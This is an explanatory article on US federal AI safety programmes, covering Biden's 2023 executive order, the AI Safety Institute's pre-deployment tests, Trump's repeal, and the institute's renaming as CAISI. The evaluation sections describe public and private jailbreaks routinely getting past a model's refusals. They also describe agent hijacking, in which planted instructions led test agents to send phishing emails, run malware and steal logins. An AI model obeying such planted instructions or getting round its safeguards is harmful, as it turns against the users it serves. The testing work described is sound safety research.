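# Cuts to US federal AI safety programmes and how industry responded

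## What the federal government tested and oversaw by the end of 2024

The US federal AI safety programmes are the offices, legal duties and agreements through which the government tests AI systems or oversees their safety. Some concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies build, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The rest belong to older agencies that oversee weapons, computer networks or cars and took on AI as it spread into the things they already checked. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has repealed, shrunk or redirected several of these programmes, left others in place and rebuilt one.

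At the end of 2024, federal testing and oversight of frontier AI models were new and mostly voluntary. President Joe Biden's administration had put nearly all of them in place since July 2023.

### Voluntary commitments, an executive order and an institute

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made commitments on the safety of their AI products. The law firm Jones Day counted eight commitments and described them as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised new security testing, protection for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary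 AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The companies and the administration treated the commitments as a stopgap. According to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which the White House published, the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration said at the time that it would develop an executive order and pursue legislation. The order came three months later, but Congress had still passed no such law when Biden left office.

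Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of it dealt with subjects such as workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, but section 4 contained the core of federal policy on dangerous capabilities. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples.

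The compulsory part came next. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company building a sufficiently powerful model. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, from a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. (At that speed a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold.)

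The reporting section required companies to hand over information, including the results of their own tests, but did not oblige them to give government testers access to their models. Companies complied at least in part. The Department of Commerce wrote in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of red-team results, training plans and large clusters. By then, the department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finalised it.

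On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, particularly to evaluate the most advanced models. The order's sections on testing and reporting assign the work to the Commerce Secretary and NIST without naming an institute, and Commerce created one to carry it out. Revoking the order therefore did not by itself undo the institute, as Meyer noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025).

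Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. In April, Commerce added five more people to the leadership, including Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, as head of AI safety, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. The institute launched a consortium of companies, universities, unions and nonprofits in February with more than 200 members, and it had about 280 by October.

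That same month Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. A White House fact sheet in the archive of the American Presidency Project describes the institute as industry's "primary port of contact" in the government, with better channels to the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy. The memorandum gave the institute its strongest mandate yet, but companies could still refuse testing. The law firm Covington, in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), described the testing it called for as voluntary, unclassified and pre-deployment.

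### How a pre-deployment evaluation worked

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its public release. The institute's work on these evaluations began with memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after release and work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the UK AI Safety Institute). The agreements were voluntary, and Jackson, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), described them as not legally binding.

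The joint US-UK evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, illustrates the rest of the process. Frontier models have since advanced far beyond that one, so its scores are useful now only as an example of what such a test produced. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), it was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before release.

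Before the release, both institutes had access to an early version for a limited period. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran draft tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that might have held the model back. They then fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and reviewed and wrote up the results. The practice round matters because a model that fails due to a broken test looks safer than it is.

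Many of the tasks required the model to take actions as well as give answers. The testers connected it to software that gave it a description of the task and a list of tools, ran the commands it proposed on an isolated virtual computer, and returned the results to it. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. For comparison, the institutes ran similar tests on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were already public. A new model that can do something harmful adds less risk if a public model can already do it.

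The two institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The main scores outside biology and safeguards, from US AISI and UK AISI's report and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, were these:

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
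| 29 cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

In the cyber challenges, the model has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, which is reasonable because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. An "apprentice" here means someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

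The samples were small. On the apprentice tasks, the difference between 36% and 29% was one task, five solved against four. On the American set, the new model solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error. The cyber results are therefore decent evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but weak evidence of smaller differences. All the models failed the three tasks rated at practitioner level or above in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The British testers also gave the new model hints or corrected its course on some tasks it had failed alone, to learn how much human help it would need to complete them.

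In biology, the US institute tested the model on the 1,166 questions in five of the eight sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. The model scored well below human experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about level with them on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when the testers gave it software for handling sequences. This supports testing models with tools, since real users have them. The questions covered ordinary research skills, and the institute acknowledged that it had not directly tested knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute ran its own biology tests but did not publish them.

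Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round the refusal. The US institute tested the model's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks and in most cases got answers that the model should have withheld. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards too. NIST added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a developer may have protections beyond a model's built-in refusals.

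The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release, so the company had a chance to act on them beforehand. The public saw them on 19 November, four weeks after the release. NIST's summary does not record any changes Anthropic made in response.

A second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the cyber tests this time, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The model solved 45% of the same 40 public cyber challenges, against 35% for the best reference model. The institutes received an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their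 software to compensate, and cautioned that a better-optimised version might score higher on many of the tests.

### What the institute could not do

The US AI Safety Institute could not compel a developer to give it a model, block or delay a release, or fine anyone. By late October 2024 it had testing agreements with two developers, and either could legally have declined to hand over its next model. When the testers got past Claude's safeguards, they had no authority to do more than tell Anthropic. They might not have stopped the release even if they could, given how common the weakness was. In their report, the two institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

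The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes. The AI institute, by contrast, ran tests and wrote voluntary guidance, with no binding standard behind either. It had technical staff and access to specialists elsewhere in government, and it could publish, which was probably the closest thing it had to a sanction.

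### Why an executive order is easier to remove than a statute

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can use powers that Congress has already granted, as Biden's Executive Order 14110 did with the Defense Production Act, but the President decides whether to use them, and a successor can reverse that decision by signing another order. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through one lettered item in a list within another order, according to a note to the US Code on CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the executive branch was no longer instructed to use it for AI reports.

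Passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the President's signature, so an office that Congress created by statute survives a change of President, at least on paper. This protection is limited because authorisation, the law that establishes a body or sets how much it may spend, is separate from appropriation, the law that provides the money. An office can keep all its legal powers while losing most of the people who exercise them.

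The testing centre, as the AI Safety Institute and its renamed successors are called here, had only an indirect basis in law. Its parent agency, NIST, has a statutory basis, and in 2020 Congress gave NIST work on AI standards in the National AI Initiative Act. But by the end of 2024 no statute established the institute itself, so a Commerce Secretary could rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

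The table lists the testing centre and the reporting duties alongside three older bodies that also faced cuts after January 2025. One is the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently reviews whether weapons work and are safe.

| Programme | Legal basis at the end of 2024 | Was its power binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre (US AI Safety Institute) | Commerce Department decision at the President's direction, inside NIST; no statute of its own | No: access by voluntary agreement |
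| Reporting duties for developers of the largest models | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Yes, but only for information |
| DOT&E | Statute of 1983 | Partly: it approves operational test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress, but cannot itself cancel a weapon |
| CISA | Statute of 2018 | Partly: its directives bind civilian federal agencies, while most of its work with companies is voluntary |
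| Road safety regulator | Statutes of 1966 and 1970 | Yes: vehicle standards, recalls and fines |

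## The repeal of the 2023 executive order on AI

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other orders and memoranda from the Biden years. The opening section of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives his reasons as diversity programmes, border policy, and the cost of climate policy to consumers and businesses. Trump's order mentions AI only when it cites the title of Biden's.

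The repeal ended one binding duty on AI developers, which was to report to the Commerce Department on their largest models and computing clusters. It also ended a long list of instructions to federal agencies. Much of what agencies had already done under the old order stayed in place for the time being, but Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. The US AI Safety Institute remained in place, as did Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, although Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due within 45 days. An order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed days before the repeal also stayed in force until Trump revoked it on 23 July, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

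Biden's order had also told the Commerce Department to propose a second reporting scheme, under which US cloud providers would report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The legal power for this came from a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, in force since 2015. Trump's repeal dropped the instruction, but he kept the emergency power, notifying the Speaker of the House in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect.

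### Who had to report, and what

The main reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, defined these as models that work across a wide range of contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

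A company can't be sure before training whether a model will meet that description, but it can count the computing operations it plans to use. This is probably why Biden set the interim threshold in operations, at 10^26 for general models.

Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote its guidance on testing, the requirement for test results applied to four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. It covered tests that "the company has conducted" but did not require companies to conduct any, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report on that subject.

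Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful case because Meta published the numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, or weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is also 3.8 × 10^25, or 38% of the threshold, so this model alone would not have triggered a report. But Meta would have had to report to Commerce once it showed an intent to build a successor with three times the compute.

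### From a single survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected the first reports through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, the bureau announced in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that it planned to require regular reports.

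The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to email the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any sufficiently large computing cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order. The company would then have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything else. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

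The bureau also changed the definition of a large cluster, raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained mainly on biological data, which have a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

Public comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from mid-November. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order behind it, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory.

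The bureau had cited three authorities for the rule: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 executive order that gave Commerce powers under the Act, and Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked only the last, so in principle Commerce could probably send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law.

### The replacement order and agencies' own use of AI

Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. He argued that existing AI policies acted as "barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country needed AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not specify which parts of Biden's order were barriers, or mention the reporting duty or the Defense Production Act in the text.

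The new order does not require developers to do any testing or reporting. Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance", and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might hinder the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.

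Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revise two of its memoranda within 60 days. Akin's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes them as guidance for agencies using AI (M-24-10) and requirements for agencies buying it (M-24-18). The budget office replaced both in April 2025 with memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22. It kept the post of chief AI officer in each agency and still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and to assess its effects. The government did not, however, replace its reporting rules for AI developers.

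### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security lost its AI advisers in two steps, neither of which depended on the repeal. It had set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board under Biden's order to advise the Secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). The board could recommend safeguards but not impose them.

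On 20 January 2025 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of all the department's advisory committees. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Satter reported for Reuters that members were "welcome to reapply". In a letter of 29 January that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published, a senator accepted that every President has a right to his own advisers, but called dismissing them all with no replacements ready "brash and shortsighted".

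At that point the board still existed but had no members. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it and seven other advisory bodies with effect from 7 March, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice cites a February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and the best interest of the department, and gives no reason specific to AI. Congress had required some of the department's committees by law, but this one was discretionary, so the Secretary could close it with a two-page notice.

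### The dispute over the reporting duty

The duty required little staff time, although opponents could argue that it burdened innovation and stretched the Defense Production Act. The bureau estimated that the proposed rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. With five, it would be 1,000 hours each, which a frontier developer could still easily manage.

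A more serious concern was keeping the reported information secret. Companies would have had to disclose training plans six months ahead, along with how they guarded their weights, and a single federal office holding all of this would have been an obvious target for foreign spies. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. It could also have asked companies about other matters relevant to safety or national security. With a fixed threshold, more companies would have had to report as computing got cheaper. The bureau expected this, though it could have raised the threshold.

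The legal objection seems stronger. The Defense Production Act lets the President demand reports to administer it, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The bureau reasoned that military manufacturers were starting to build AI into aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software. It concluded that the government needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them.

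Questions about the number and security of suppliers fit the Act fairly well. It is harder to see how testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological weapon measures the defence industry's capacity. The bureau answered that the results would show whether the industry needed investment to counter such dangers. By that reasoning, the government could demand permanent safety reports on almost any general-purpose technology that defence contractors buy. Supporters could reply that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and that Congress wrote the power to demand information in very broad terms. The repeal removed the immediate need for a court to settle the matter. Even if the objection is right, it supports putting the reporting duty in its own statute at least as much as it supports dropping it.

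The best argument for the reporting duty is that it was compulsory for any US developer above the threshold, unlike the testing centre's voluntary agreements. It also covered things that testing a finished model cannot reveal, such as what a company plans to train next and how well it protects its model weights. Without it, no general federal rule required frontier developers to provide this information.

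But the government saw only what companies chose to test and how they described it. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS proposed a partial remedy, a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could also report. The public would have seen almost nothing, because the Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how useful the 2024 survey was.

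The timing probably made the repeal more harmful than it looked, because the reporting duty lapsed at about the time that released models began to cross the threshold. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". In February 2025, a month after the repeal, xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI, the research group whose tracking the bureau had cited, has estimated that the model's training used several times 10^26 operations.

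The administration later addressed some of the same issues through voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model with advanced cyber capabilities before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that by 13 October the administration had still not published the framework for its dealings with developers, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

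That month officials also began to describe the reporting of security incidents as compulsory. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on advanced AI, told Axios that companies had a national security duty to report and remedy such incidents involving their models. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a third-hand account of the Axios story, adds that the report did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or punish companies that failed to report. Companies would also report incidents only after they happened, whereas Biden's reporting duty covered training that had not yet begun. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a rule requiring companies to tell Washington how they use AI to build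 new models.

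## The AI Safety Institute in 2025: dismissals, a new name and a new mandate

Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110 left the US AI Safety Institute in place, but the institute soon had no permanent leader. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left on 5 February 2025 after about a year in the job, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Meyer reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute.

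### The dismissals at NIST

On 19 February two news organisations reported that NIST was about to dismiss a large part of its newer staff. Axios, in *Scoop*, put the number at 497 and wrote that the institute "is gutted". Bloomberg Government, in *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), put it at up to roughly 500 and said only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Some of its sources said officials had not yet decided how many people to dismiss.

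Both reports concerned probationary employees, who are usually in the first year or two of a post and are easier for the government to dismiss than other staff. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer, so heavy losses there seemed likely. The same was true of NIST's CHIPS offices, which distribute semiconductor subsidies under a 2022 law. Axios' breakdown of the 497 gave no figure for the institute, but it included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the CHIPS staff working on manufacturing incentives and 67% of those working on research and development.

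The actual cut was much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that the cut included no technical staff. Taking Meyer's figure of roughly 3,400 NIST employees, the shares are:

| | People | Share of NIST staff |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dismissals, as Axios reported in February | 497 | 14.6% |
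| Actual dismissals on 3 March | 73 | 2.1% |
| – in the CHIPS offices | 42 | 1.2% |
| – elsewhere in NIST | 31 | 0.9% |

So the department dismissed about one person for every seven on the February list, and well over half of those dismissed worked in the semiconductor programme. If Axios was right about technical staff, the postdoctoral researchers probably kept their jobs in this round.

It is unclear why the number fell so far. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) describes one possible influence. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to dismiss people, and the office had changed its guidance to say it was not requiring dismissals. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, had begun to take people back. Commerce still dismissed people, though perhaps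 fewer than it would have otherwise.

Neither Axios nor Route Fifty said how many of the 73, if any, worked at the AI Safety Institute. Axios' count implies at most 31, and only if every dismissal outside the CHIPS offices fell on one small unit. The maximum could be higher, because Route Fifty described the other 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS Act that let NIST recruit experts in several critical technologies, so some of them may have worked on something other than semiconductors. The statement that no technical staff lost their jobs is better evidence that the institute's testers were kept on, although it comes from Axios' unnamed sources and doesn't cover policy or administrative staff.

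Apart from the dismissals, Kelly announced her departure from the institute two weeks before the February reports. Other staff may have resigned or taken a buyout during the year, but neither NIST nor Commerce appears to have published a count. Kelly's is the only named departure in the record, which does not support the claim that the March dismissals gutted the institute.

Some commentary had already treated the forecast as settled. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who received doctorates in AI in 2022. That comparison would have overstated the loss of AI expertise even if all 497 had gone, because the list included much of the CHIPS staff, many of whom were administering subsidies. He is more convincing on the broader point that the threat of dismissal, whether or not it was carried out, could deter people who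 might have joined the government.

### New instructions for partner researchers

In early March NIST also revised the cooperative research and development agreement for members of the institute's consortium. Such agreements are standard contracts between federal laboratories and outside partners. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told partner scientists in the new version to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the earlier version, NIST had strongly encouraged technical work on finding and correcting discrimination by AI models, particularly discrimination based on gender, race, age or economic inequality.

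This account is second-hand and slightly careless. The article says the agreement went out in early March, yet it still describes NIST as preparing to make the 497 dismissals. Even so, the change in wording probably happened roughly as Biometric Update described it. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. The mandate that Commerce published in June also uses none of the three phrases.

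It is hard to say how much research the change stopped, because the old agreement encouraged work on discrimination without requiring it, and universities could still do so outside the consortium. But researchers lost a federal partner for that work, which made their methods less likely to end up in NIST's guidance. The consortium kept "Safety" in its name until 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium.

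### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives as his reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said these standards would no longer limit innovators.

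Lutnick's complaint about censorship is hard to defend as a description of the institute, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone. He had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January. Meyer quotes him calling the agency "an essential hub of knowledge" and asking for light-touch AI standards, modelled on those for cybersecurity, that the rest of the world would follow. The mandate he issued in June is closer to what he said at the hearing than to his complaint, since it keeps the technical unit and gives it a larger role in promoting American standards.

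The old aims come mainly from a strategic vision that Commerce released in May 2024. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarises them, and Biden's National Security Memorandum that October added the institute's role as industry's contact in government. Set against the six tasks in Lutnick's statement, they compare as follows:

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
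|---|---|---|
| General aim | Advance the science, practice and adoption of AI safety | Help industry to harness and secure the potential of commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Relation to industry | Primary port of contact in the government | Primary point of contact in the government |
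| Tests of models | Voluntary, unclassified, before release | Voluntary, unclassified, with no timing given |
| Guidance | Voluntary, on safe development and red-teaming | Voluntary, on security, with help for industry to write standards |
| Foreign models | Published tests covered American models | Assess capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Joint tests with the UK and a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards |

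CAISI kept much of the institute's old mandate, including the role as industry's contact, the voluntary agreements and the unclassified tests. It also stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed a week later in slides for an advisory committee, and still had no statute of its own.

The new mandate dropped two of the three kinds of risk, those to individual rights and to public safety. A model that discriminates against job applicants harms individual rights but does not threaten national security in the ordinary sense, and a model that gives dangerous medical advice threatens public safety. The old institute could treat both as part of its job, but its published evaluations in 2024 concentrated on biology, cyber, software and safeguards, so the remit narrowed more than the testing did.

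"Demonstrable" is the most consequential word in the list because it counts against dangers that nobody has yet been able to show in a test. It changes little for cyber and biological risks, since a tester can give a model a break-in task or a laboratory question and score the result. Biden's order had named evading human control through deception as one way a model could pose a serious risk. Lutnick's statement doesn't mention this, but it introduces its three examples with "such as", so CAISI could still test for loss of control if its leaders decided that the risk was demonstrable enough. The statement also asks CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems.

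The largest additions to the mandate concern other countries. U.S. Department of Commerce material from May 2024 described working with partners abroad so that societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust would write the rules for AI. Late that year, Commerce and the State Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, which still appears on NIST's list of the unit's activities. CAISI's task is to guard American companies against foreign rules. That work suits trade negotiators more than testers, and it commits a technical body to a position before it has measured anything.

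Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported both a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

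MacKenzie's reading fits the testing provisions, while Carvao's fits the stated purpose. The mandate has lasted under the unit's autumn 2026 name. NIST's page for the unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the 2025 wording about industry's point of contact but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems".

### The AI Action Plan

The action plan that Trump had ordered in January came out in July 2025. It gave CAISI two main testing jobs. One was to work with leading American AI developers, according to NIST. The other was to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The June mandate already required CAISI to assess adversaries' systems, but the plan added an instruction to publish the results.

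According to the think tank Brookings, the plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, which Congress had told NIST to write (House Science Committee, 2026), is a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and manage the dangers of the AI they use. The plan told agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias".

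The framework is voluntary, so the deletions don't prohibit anything. But organisations use a framework like this partly as a checklist, and a company working through the revised version would have less reason to ask whether its chatbot spreads false information. The deletions would therefore have a practical effect, though more on the framework's readers than on CAISI's testers.

CAISI looked for more people to carry out the plan. In *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs, come as guest researchers or collaborate through nonprofits. The call suggests that NIST was not quietly closing its testing unit, but it doesn't show how many people the agency hired.

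Some technical work continued after the change of name. In January 2025, while still the AI Safety Institute, the unit described ways to improve tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in emails or websites that an AI agent reads for a user, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. In a later post, NIST still called hijacking a key area of focus for CAISI and referred to the earlier work. CAISI included the tests in its first large evaluation of Chinese models.

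### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies, so that developers could not have trained their models on them.

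The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every performance benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". It is unclear from NIST's summary whether this means more than 20 percentage points or more than 20% above DeepSeek's total.

NIST announced that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model that performed at a similar level for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini, the small version of GPT-5. The comparison shows that a buyer could get DeepSeek's level of performance for less from OpenAI, but not that American models in general cost less. The larger ones may well have cost more.

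In the security tests for agent hijacking, the testers built agents on each model and exposed them to malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so hijacking could still be rare even on R1-0528.

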